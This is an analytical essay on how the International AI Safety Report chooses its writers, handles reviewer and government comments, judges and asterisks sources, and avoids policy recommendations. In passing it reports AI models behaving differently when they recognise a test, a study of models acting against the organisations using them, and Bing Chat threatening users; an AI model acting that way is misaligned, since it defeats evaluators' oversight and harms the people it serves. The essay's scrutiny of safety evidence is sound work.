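# How the International AI Safety Report Selects, Reviews and Presents Evidence

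## Who writes the report, who reviews it, and who has the last word?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The idea dates from the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to develop a shared scientific understanding of the subject, and the UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver it. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing.

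The writers assess existing studies and summarise them for policymakers. They run no experiments for the report. The latest edition also uses some new scenarios and forecasts from two outside bodies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Three main editions have appeared so far. The first was the Interim Report, titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Two full editions followed, the 2025 Report, titled *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), and the 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Two shorter Key Updates, published during 2025, covered new developments.

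| Edition | Published | Summit it was meant to inform | Experts, by its own count | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | India | over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

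The expert counts include many people who did not write the report. About 75 experts contributed to the Interim Report, of whom 16 formed the writing group and 32 sat on the panel of government and international nominees. The writing team for the 2026 Report has just over 30 members.

### What the rules allow each body to do

The Principles and Procedures, which the UK government published on 1 February 2024 as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), set out the rules in 33 numbered paragraphs. Some cover the quality of sources and neutrality on policy, and most of the rest assign responsibilities.

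As Chair, Bengio holds nearly all the formal power. He has final authority over the report's scope, who writes it and its content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the Senior Advisers, a group of leading researchers who guide the writers and read the draft.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each nation present at Bletchley could nominate a member, and the EU, the UN and later the OECD have also nominated members. The Panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. Its members' role is limited to commenting on drafts. The Panel does not vote on the text and, unlike the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the text does not need line-by-line approval from governments.

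Panel members come from government, academia and industry. As of July 2025, the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included France's national coordinator for AI, professors from Brazil, China and India, and the chief technology officer of Sony Group, whom Japan had nominated. Members check the draft on behalf of governments, and the same notice also gave them the task of sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries.

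The third body is the Secretariat, the staff who run the process. They manage the recruitment of writers and advise the Chair on whom to choose and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. They also convene the Panel, collate its comments and coordinate the edits that follow. Most of this is administration, and the Secretariat decides nothing about content. But because every government comment reaches the writers through the Secretariat, it can influence the outcome more than its formal powers suggest.

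### The path of a draft

According to Bengio and colleagues, the writing team for the 2026 Report worked under the Chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and three chapter leads. The team sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject, then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society.

The 24 Senior Advisers hold differing views on AI. They include the economist Daron Acemoglu; Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence; and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. If a draft leaned heavily towards one camp, a critic from the other would at least have seen it before publication.

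The industry reviewers came from 18 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These firms build the systems the report assesses and wrote many of the safety policies it describes, so they were commenting on accounts of their own conduct.

The writers and the Chair decided what to do with these comments. Their stated duty is to "consider" feedback and to incorporate it "where appropriate", which doesn't oblige them to accept or answer any comment. This protects the text from pressure, since they can refuse changes requested by a company or a ministry. It also makes the review hard for outsiders to check. The contents page of the 2026 Report lists no annex of comments and replies, and without one readers cannot tell whether a sentence was softened because a reviewer had better evidence or because a reviewer disliked it.

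Companies did not always have this access. Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the Interim Report "to avoid conflicts of interest". In the same note, he gave two reasons to include them: companies drive most of the advances in AI, and they do much of the research on its risks, which the report cites anyway. He invited them to submit evidence for the next edition, and by the 2025 Report they were reviewing drafts. Bengio thanks 14 companies there, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The 2026 list adds OpenAI and no longer includes Zhipu.

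Involving developers makes sense because they know things about their systems that nobody else does, and they can catch factual errors that an academic would miss. But the conflict of interest that Bengio named in 2024 remains. The report used to guard against it by excluding industry, and now relies on its writers' judgement. Even the original exclusion was incomplete, because the Panel that read the Interim Report already included the Sony executive. He represented Japan and not his company, but he still worked for Sony.

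### When reviewers disagree

Under the rules, when Panel members disagree, the Chair and the Secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If meetings fail to produce one, the Chair decides the substance. Panel members then receive a near-final version, and anyone who still objects can have the differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix. A dissenting government can therefore put its objection on record, but it cannot hold up publication.

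One Panel member used this right in the Interim Report. On a page headed "Differing views", Bengio records two notes from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who then worked at Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, Seoighe found the report's tone "excessively negative" and worried that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the flow of information, and to look at regulatory approaches as well as technical ones. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before systems are developed and deployed, and called the absence of this topic "a significant omission".

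It is unclear how much effect this had. Compared with the Interim Report's, the introductory page of the 2025 Report adds a line saying that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications. This may be a response to the complaint about tone or a coincidence. The series has moved away from what Seoighe asked for on rights. The 2026 Report narrowed its focus to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues present it as a complement to other assessments that cover broader concerns such as human rights. The Chair decides the scope, so Seoighe could not take the objection any further.

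The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 Reports list no section of differing views. The rules allow dissent in a footnote, so one could appear there. More likely, nobody asked to include a dissent, either because later drafts addressed members' objections or because members saw little to gain from a paragraph at the back of a long document.

The United States distanced itself in another way, by leaving the Panel. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the Panel for the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and by July 2025 Abby Warren, from the department's legal office, had taken the seat. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*'s second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a Panel of 30 countries. Three months later, the United States was missing from the list in the 2026 Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and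 Prunkl, 2026), published on Bengio's own website, gives the number of nominating nations as 29.

When the report was published, Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back it. He said American officials had commented on earlier versions but then chose not to sign the final one. No reason has been made public, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. The officials may have disliked the content, but the US was also withdrawing from other international arrangements, and it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that same January.

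One odd thing about the refusal is that the US had nothing to formally endorse. The published rules contain no signing step, and every edition carries a disclaimer separating its content from the views of the governments that supported it. But a country's name on the Panel list seems to count as a form of support, since the US would otherwise have had little reason to withhold its own. The 2026 Report makes the absence of the US easy to miss by referring to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true of 29 countries and three organisations taken together.

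### How independent are the writers?

All three editions say that the experts writing them had full discretion over the content. The UK government went further when it released the 2025 Report, saying "There was no industry or government influence over the content." Taken literally, that cannot be right, because on the same page the government credits "valuable input" from industry leaders and says the writers included feedback where needed. It would be more defensible to say that neither governments nor companies had control over the content, and the rules support that claim.

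The UK government is nonetheless closely involved in the report. It commissioned the report and owns the copyright. It also employs most of the Secretariat, which collates the comments. Of the 14 Secretariat staff named in the 2026 Report, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five work at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute founded by Bengio, the report's Chair. The UK government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the Secretariat until they settle on a permanent international home for it.

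Of these ties, the copyright probably matters least, because the Open Government Licence lets anyone copy and adapt the report, leaving the UK little control over the text after publication. Staffing matters more, because the series could hardly continue in its present form if the UK stopped paying for it. That gives the writers a reason to stay on good terms with the UK government. The published record shows no sign that the UK has used this position to alter a finding. There is also some evidence of the writers' independence in the fact that the report came out even though the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, withheld its support.

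Personal interests are harder to judge because little about them is public. Principle 7 of the rules asks for transparency about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". In practice, the contributor lists usually give only a name and an employer. A few entries add slightly more. For example, two Senior Advisers to the Interim Report have notes that they contributed before taking jobs at Meta and at the US AI Safety Institute. The lists don't include research funding, shareholdings or consulting work, which medical journals routinely ask their authors to declare. About 70 "informal reviewers" of the 2026 Report are listed by name only.

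At least five organisations on the 2026 list of civil society reviewers also had staff on the writing team: SaferAI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. The field is small, and the overlap doesn't mean that anyone reviewed their own section, but these five organisations were not reviewing the draft as outsiders. The civil society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, which would fit better among the companies.

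The Chair's interests matter most, given his powers, and Bengio is open about his posts. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair, gives his roles at Mila and at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer forms of AI. The UN's *Panel Members* page shows that he also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to which the 2026 Report leaves some of the broader questions. He has said publicly for years that advanced AI could endanger humanity. None of this disqualifies him, and a chair with no views on the subject would know too little to do the job. But someone with a well-known position on the risks has the last word on how to describe them, and the main checks on him are the advisers he appoints and the report's own Panel, which he can overrule.

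It is unclear whether these rules still apply. The paragraphs on organisation and disputes covered only the first two publications, the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and were to be reviewed and updated before any more. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, which hosts the rules, records only one change up to July 2025, to the list of Panel members. New editions now appear on the report's own website, which may also have a revised version of the rules. The 2026 Report describes a process much like the old one, with the Chair in charge and the Panel advising, but that description does not mention a Panel member's right to have a dissent printed.

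## Which sources count as evidence, and how are they marked?

The writers may cite research that hasn't been peer-reviewed. Under Principle 9 of the UK government's rules, "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed". Peer review is the checking of a paper by independent specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. It often takes months, so many AI researchers first post their work online as a preprint. If the writers cited only peer-reviewed work, they would miss much of the newest research and nearly everything that AI companies publish about their own models. Under the same principle, the writers should be rigorous "in citing only high-quality sources", though the rules don't define high quality.

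### Six signs of a good source

In the Interim Report, Bengio filled this gap with six criteria. By these, a high-quality source has:

- an original contribution that advances the field
- comprehensive engagement with earlier research, accurately interpreted
- a good-faith discussion of possible objections
- a clear description of its methods and a critical discussion of why the authors chose them
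- a clear statement of the limits of those methods
- influence in the scientific community

These standards are for academic papers, but AI researchers also read many other kinds of documents. In a system card, for example, a company explains how it trained and tested a new model. The 2026 Report cites several, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. System cards do well on originality because often only the developer could have run the tests before release. They usually list some limitations, and they are influential because researchers read them closely.

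System cards do worse on methods. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers have incentives to keep important information private. Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests in full. System cards also rarely survey other research. To meet the criterion on objections, a company would have to argue fairly against its own product when launching it. Some companies do publish unflattering results, but a reader cannot tell what they left out.

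A carefully written preprint can meet the first five criteria as soon as it is posted, because they all concern the paper itself, but influence takes time. The 2026 Report, published in February, cites *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a preprint from December 2025 that hardly anyone could have built on by then. The preprint's first author, Malcolm Murray, is one of the report's chapter leads, so the report's writers saw it unusually early.

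Bengio probably didn't mean the six points as a checklist. He wrote that the criteria "include" them, which leaves room for others, and he didn't say how many a source must meet. Some references in the 2026 list could hardly meet any of the six, such as product pages from the AI companies Midjourney and Manus, FBI warnings about fraud, and a *New York Times* article on the shortage of AI chips. A product page is good evidence that a product exists. It would make sense to apply the criteria only where a source supports a scientific claim, but Bengio didn't draw that distinction.

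More seriously, a study could meet all six criteria and still be wrong. None of them covers whether another team has repeated the work or who paid for it. Influence is perhaps the least reassuring criterion, since a paper can become influential because it is startling or comes from a famous laboratory.

The 2025 Report repeats the six points almost word for word but calls them "indicators" instead of criteria. The 2026 Report drops them from its introduction, along with the admission that some sources are not peer-reviewed and the commitment to cite only good ones. The introduction states only that the analysis draws on "a broad range of scientific, technical, and socioeconomic evidence", though Bengio and colleagues may well still use the old list.

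### What the asterisk marks

All three editions mark company involvement with an asterisk, both in the reference list and beside the reference number in the main text. This lets readers see it next to the claim, which is useful because companies in this field study their own products.

The criteria for the asterisk have changed. The Interim Report used it for anything published by an AI company, and for preprints with at least half of their authors at one. The 2025 Report kept this rule but specified for-profit companies. The 2026 Report extended the rule from preprints to papers of any kind, and raised the threshold from at least half of the authors to more than half. It calls the marked sources "industry-affiliated references".

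The new definition does not match the list that follows it. Reference 43 is "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading AI models. It has no asterisk, although all eight authors did the work at Google and six gave Google as their affiliation. Reference 27, the *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, has no asterisk either, although it came mainly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of biological molecules. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions and Google's paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting are also unmarked.

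The old rule explains all four cases, because it counted authors only for preprints and these papers appeared in a journal or in conference proceedings. The writers seem to have changed the definition but kept marking references as before.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" is a Google paper on image recognition. The Interim Report cites the conference version without an asterisk, and the 2026 Report cites the preprint with one. Both versions have the same authors. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is a preprint with four authors, one at Google, one at OpenAI and two at the University of California, Berkeley. Exactly half of its authors therefore worked at companies, which is enough for an asterisk under the old rule but not under the new one. The 2026 list nevertheless gives it an asterisk.

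Some markings look wrong under either rule. Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study of how AI models might act against the organisations using them, on its own website, but the reference has no asterisk. A British survey about deepfakes has one, although it came from the Alan Turing Institute, which is not a company. Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the survey, is a Senior Adviser to the report. It is also unclear which firms count as AI companies. A report by the consultancy McKinsey has an asterisk, but one by Deeptrace, a firm that sold deepfake detection, does not. In the 2025 Report, Bengio warned readers not to treat the marking as exhaustive. The 2026 note omits this warning, but readers still need it.

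The rule would miss a good deal even if the writers applied it perfectly. One reference is a study of how people use ChatGPT for emotional support, carried out by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study has no asterisk because only four of its eleven authors, less than half, worked at OpenAI. The asterisk also doesn't cover company grants to academics, or cases where the writers cite themselves. In a run of 40 references on risk management, at least four have an author on the 2026 writing team. Some self-citation is unavoidable in a small field. An asterisk is still informative, but readers can conclude very little when a source doesn't have one.

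### Counting the references

The 2026 report numbers its references in the order it first cites them, so a run of consecutive numbers usually belongs to one subject. The table below covers three such runs. In the table, preprints include company reports posted on a preprint site.

| References | Main subject | Total | With asterisk | Preprints | Journal or conference papers | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
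| 1–40 | AI products | 40 | 31 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 282–316 | Deepfakes and fraud | 35 | 2 | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| 990–1029 | Risk management | 40 | 8 | 15 | 17 | 8 |

Most of the references in the first row support a table of current AI products, and for most products the report cites the developer's own document. That document is enough to show that a product such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 exists, without an independent study.

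The references on deepfakes come mostly from outside the industry, because psychologists, lawyers and the police can study the victims and the fake images without a company's help. The references on risk management come from both inside and outside. Much of the subject is what developers do within their own firms, and the primary documents are their published policies. Academics and think tanks write about those policies, often in preprints.

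The table also supports the suspicion about the old rule. All 41 asterisks are on preprints or on documents that companies published themselves. None of the 44 journal and conference papers has one, not even the AlphaFold 3 paper.

The three runs cover 115 of more than 1,100 references and are not a random sample, so they cannot give a share for the whole report. Each source is also counted only once, at its first appearance. The passage on analysing risks cites several company documents that first appeared in earlier chapters and so fall outside the run from 990 to 1029. The 8 asterisks in that row therefore understate how much the passage relies on companies.

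The preprint column has the opposite fault, because it includes some work that has since passed peer review. "Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI Are All Broken" even appears in the list twice, once as a conference paper and once as a preprint. Journal articles are not always peer reviewed either, and three of the deepfake papers come from American law reviews, which students usually edit. Counting references also doesn't show how much depends on each source, since a single reference may support a major conclusion while thirty others fill in a table.

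### How the text conveys strength

Readers have to rely on the wording to tell whether a finding is solid, because an asterisk doesn't indicate this. In its rules, the UK government asks the writers to make clear where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and acknowledge the limits of the evidence.

The 2026 Report calls the evidence base "uneven" in its introduction. It describes the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For risks that may come from future systems, it relies on theory, modelling exercises and laboratory studies. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence.

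Laboratory studies need careful wording, because people and AI systems may behave differently outside the laboratory. The summary of the research on manipulation is a good example. It reports that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing "in experimental settings", and states separately that manipulation with AI is not yet widespread in the real world. On cyberattacks, the summary likewise specifies that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in "one competition".

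The International AI Safety Report also acknowledges weaknesses in the tests it relies on. It describes an "evaluation gap": results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. The report also warns that when testers attack a system and find no problem, this does not show that the risk is low. These cautions apply to much of the evidence elsewhere in the report.

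The findings on biological weapons show how much can depend on phrasing. The Interim Report said that the few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. The 2026 Report says that several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The later finding is more worrying, but it means that the companies' tests failed to exclude this possibility. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that the models do help novices.

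The executive summary of the 2026 Report is less careful about marking sources. It has no reference numbers and therefore no asterisks. On the page before the summary, the Report attributes evidence about real cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies", but in the summary it states as fact that criminal groups and state-associated attackers are using AI in their operations. The claim may well be true, and companies are well placed to see such misuse. But the many ministers who will read only the summary won't learn that companies supplied the analyses.

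The 2026 Report also uses words for probability loosely. It says in its opening pages that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of office and other knowledge work, and that fewer than 10% of people "likely" use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The first is a prediction about the economy, and the second is an estimate of something measurable today. The Report gives no numerical probability for either. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66%.

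### Scenarios and forecasts

The 2026 edition tries to be more specific about the future. It includes four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress than today's. It also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters and studies how accurate those predictions are. Bengio and colleagues say the aim is to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty.

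A scenario describes how events might unfold, with no claim that they probably will. A government can use one to test its plans, for example by checking whether its worker training programmes would cope if progress sped up. But four scenarios presented side by side can look equally probable. The executive summary does little to prevent this, since it describes a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as "plausible" without ranking them.

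Readers can later check whether a dated forecast was right, but no outcome could disprove a statement that rapid progress is possible. Forecasts are therefore a welcome addition, even though predictions about a new technology are often poor.

Both additions are hard to reconcile with the older standards. The 2026 Report's disclaimer still describes it as a synthesis of existing research, but the Report describes the scenarios and forecasts as new. Other researchers had little time to criticise this new material before publication, and it could not yet have influenced the field. The OECD supplied part of the evidence and also comments on drafts through its nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

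### How this differs from a systematic review

Medicine has a stricter way of summarising research, called the systematic review. The reviewers decide in advance which question to answer, which databases and search terms to use, and which kinds of study to include. They then report how many studies they found and why they rejected some. Many also grade their confidence in each conclusion, often on a four-step scale from high to very low. Another team can repeat the search and see whether it finds the same studies.

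Each of the three editions describes its evidence in the introduction, but none of the introductions sets out a search protocol, rules for including studies or a graded scale of confidence. The contents pages list no appendix on how the writers found their sources. The Interim Report's chapter with "methodology" in its title covers methods for testing AI systems.

Readers can therefore see what the writers cited, but not what they found and left out. This matters most where experts disagree. Two honest teams writing about whether humans could lose control of AI might choose different papers and leave quite different impressions, and readers couldn't tell from either reference list what had been omitted. The main protection is that reviewers with opposing views read the drafts and can point out missing work.

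There are good reasons not to make the whole report a systematic review. The method suits narrow questions that many similar studies have addressed, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The report covers subjects as different as computer chips, jobs and biological weapons, and some of them have few comparable studies to combine. The writers can still cite existing systematic reviews, such as one in the deepfake references that combines 56 papers on how well people can spot fakes.

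The breadth of the subject is a weaker excuse for having no confidence scale, because the climate panel covers a subject at least as broad and still attaches a confidence level to its main findings.

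## Why does the report recommend no policies, and does it keep to that?

Principle 11 of the UK government's rules bars the writers from telling governments what to do about a finding, however strong the evidence for it. Each edition restates this principle in slightly different words.

| Document | Wording |
|---|---|
| Principles and Procedures | "Reports will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations" |
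| Interim Report | "does not comment on what policy options are appropriate responses" |
| 2025 Report | "does not recommend specific policies" |
| 2026 Report | "does not make specific policy recommendations" |

Taken literally, "specific" allows general advice, which Principle 11 rules out. Bengio and colleagues probably didn't intend a change, because the 2026 Report later puts policy recommendations outside its scope without the word "specific".

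The 2026 Report also has a new note beside the list of governments that nominated the Expert Advisory Panel. It states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Panel nor the Report endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. This lets a country sit on the Panel without seeming to support another country's laws.

The rule against recommending policies has hardly changed, but the subject matter has moved closer to policy. The Interim Report covered technical ways of reducing risk and left out policy interventions. The 2026 Report also describes whistleblower protection, companies' safety frameworks and laws such as the EU AI Act, which partly meets the Irish nominee's request.

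### Reasons for neutrality

The rules give no reason for Principle 11, but one possible reason is that governments disagree about regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the EU and six countries against 15 possible measures, such as making developers register their most advanced models. In February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the UK and the US had each adopted one, a national AI institute. If the report had favoured either approach, governments that preferred the other would have found it hard to support. Because it recommends no policies, a government can accept its account of what AI can do and still reject another government's laws, though the US withheld its support anyway.

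Neutrality also protects the writers' credibility. A warning about biological weapons is easier to dismiss if the same document recommends a licensing scheme, because readers may suspect that the writers chose the evidence to fit the scheme. And a specialist in testing AI models has no special authority on how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. In the Interim Report, Bengio leaves policymakers to decide that balance and how cautious to be where a risk remains ambiguous.

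The rule against recommending policies doesn't bind Bengio, the report's Chair, when he speaks for himself. In *Yoshua Bengio* (Transformer, 2026), an interview for the launch of the 2026 Report, he said that the slow progress in managing risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Then, speaking as a researcher and not as Chair, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI, as they had with nuclear weapons. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* reports that he also called for international agreements at a panel discussion about the newly released report. He is entitled to his views, and it helps when he makes his role clear, but a minister who hears about the report from him will get advice along with the evidence and may later confuse the two.

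### The evidence dilemma

A government can act on a risk before anyone understands it well, or it can wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench a measure that doesn't work or even does harm, but the risk may cause harm while the government waits. The choice is harder with AI because capabilities improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect.

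In the 2025 Report, Bengio gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school that waited for a thorough study before changing its exams would have acted too late.

The 2026 Report traces the dilemma to two causes. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what AI models do, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. More research would help less with the second problem than with the first, because outsiders often lack the data they need.

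Bengio and colleagues give policymakers a range of options with their known limits instead of advice. For example, some governments decide which AI models to regulate based on the computing power used to train them. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a threshold based on training would miss. They also describe both sides of international coordination, which can make it harder for companies to move to countries with looser rules but limits national sovereignty and leaves less room to experiment.

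This is useful to an official who is drafting a law and wants to know where critics will attack it, but less useful to someone who has to choose between options. The chapter on risk management lists 37 practices in four alphabetical tables. That avoids implying a ranking, but it gives fishbone diagrams, a way of drawing the possible causes of an accident, as much prominence as whistleblower protection. The writers could rank the practices by the strength of the evidence without recommending any of them. They may have little basis for a ranking, though, since they describe the evidence on how well these practices work in the real world as limited.

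One of the options, the "if-then commitment", is meant to ease the dilemma. A developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the developer would tighten its security and monitoring. People who disagree about whether or when that will happen can still agree on the response. The extra safeguards that several developers added in 2025 were responses of this kind. But the method relies on tests that may miss a dangerous capability, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

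### Findings that sound like advice

A statement is a finding rather than a recommendation if evidence could show it to be false and a reader could accept it but still decide not to act on it.

One heading in the 2026 summary is "Layering multiple approaches offers more robust risk management". This is a finding rather than a recommendation, because it makes a factual claim that could be wrong, and a government could accept the claim and still decide that another layer isn't worth the money. In the 2025 Report, Bengio notes that layers of defence can bring costs and delays. The finding needed more qualification, though. Suppose two safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if the same trick defeats both, up to one in ten still gets through. Bengio and colleagues mention in the main text that the layers should be independent,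 and add that layering may do less against systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. The summary leaves out both points.

The summary also states that for AI systems to reach their full potential, "risks must be effectively managed". Earlier editions said that people could fully enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks were appropriately managed, which is true almost by definition. The 2026 version gives the reason that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. This is open to question, because Bengio and colleagues also report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, even though risk management is still at an early stage.

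This second statement is closer to advice. It sets a goal for governments and companies but leaves open whether regulators, courts or the companies themselves should pursue it. Few governments would object to the goal, so the statement does little harm to the report's neutrality, though someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated would not call the statement neutral.

The plainest policy advice in the 2026 Report is in a foreword by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, who calls responsible openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation "essential". The foreword carries his signature, but it appears one page before the statement that the Report makes no specific recommendations.

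Some readers mistake the Report's descriptions of options for recommendations. In a news item on the 2026 Report, IISD, a think tank that works on sustainable development, wrote that the Report "recommends layering multiple approaches" and "calls for" stronger critical infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content. The summary itself presents the infrastructure and detection tools only as examples of what a society could do to become more resilient. The mistake is understandable, because a heading that describes an option as "more robust" and mentions no drawbacks reads like a recommendation.

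### Choosing the subject

The 2026 Report raises a harder problem by narrowing its scope to what it calls "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues chose this scope after "extensive consultation", partly to leave broader concerns to bodies such as the UN's scientific panel. They also reason that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

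These are sensible reasons for dividing up the work, but they don't fully explain which topics stayed. Uncertainty alone cannot have decided what to keep. In the 2025 Report, Bengio listed fraud, fake intimate images, bias and privacy together as harms that were already well established. The 2026 Report keeps the first two, which it describes as well documented, but drops bias and privacy. It also drops copyright, although Bengio had described the law on it as uncertain.

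The 2026 Report also narrowed its scope in ways beyond the four dropped topics it lists in a footnote. The 2025 Report had separate sections on market concentration and on the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, but the 2026 Report has neither. Some of the material on market concentration remains in a passage on the dangers of relying on a few AI models. Yet in his interview with Transformer, Bengio said the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies gets less attention than it deserves.

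Choosing what to cover is a judgement of priority, even when nobody intends it as advice. Officials have limited time, and they will spend more of it on a risk with its own section than on one in a footnote. The effect may be greatest in countries with little AI research of their own. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticises the UN panel's report on these grounds, arguing that such countries might have no other frame of reference. They could come to rely on the International AI Safety Report in the same way.

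The narrower scope is also hard to reconcile with Principle 4 of the UK government's rules, under which reports should aim for comprehensive coverage of the risks of whichever AI systems are in scope. The report still covers general-purpose AI but leaves out several of its risks. The Chair has the final say on scope, so Bengio was probably entitled to make the change. The change doesn't break the ban on recommendations either. But it means that the report can treat some risks as more important than others while staying neutral about how to respond to them.

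### How much evidence is enough?

Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who have both been in the report's writing group for all three editions, have taken different sides on how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

Bommasani and 16 co-authors set out the cautious view in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024). Three of the co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, are Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report. The essay, in the text published by Stanford RegLab, warns that significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it is meant to address, and that policies that commit a government heavily should therefore meet a high standard of evidence. The steps it says should come first include more research on the risks, more transparency from developers and better ways to monitor harm once an AI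 system is in use.

The essay came out during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the state's governor vetoed. Transformer noted at the time that many people who called for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a language model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudices remain in the way it describes them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

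They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives but a weaker argument about AI. Much of the evidence against tobacco already existed when the industry was asking for more, while the evidence for some risks from future AI systems is thin.

The criticism of the essay's authors has a similar weakness, because a person with shares in an AI company can still be right that a hasty law might backfire. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta and Databricks, that the essay did not disclose. The authors should have told readers, and several have since declared such ties.

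The most useful part of the paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. The 15 measures in their comparison are all process rules, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

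Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", since the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork. That may be true for a company the size of Google, but the paperwork would be a greater burden for a smaller developer, and the reports are of little use unless a regulator has enough skilled staff to read them. Some of the 15 measures also go beyond paperwork. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could make the company easier to sue. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if disclosure leads to stricter laws, it will be because the information persuaded people.

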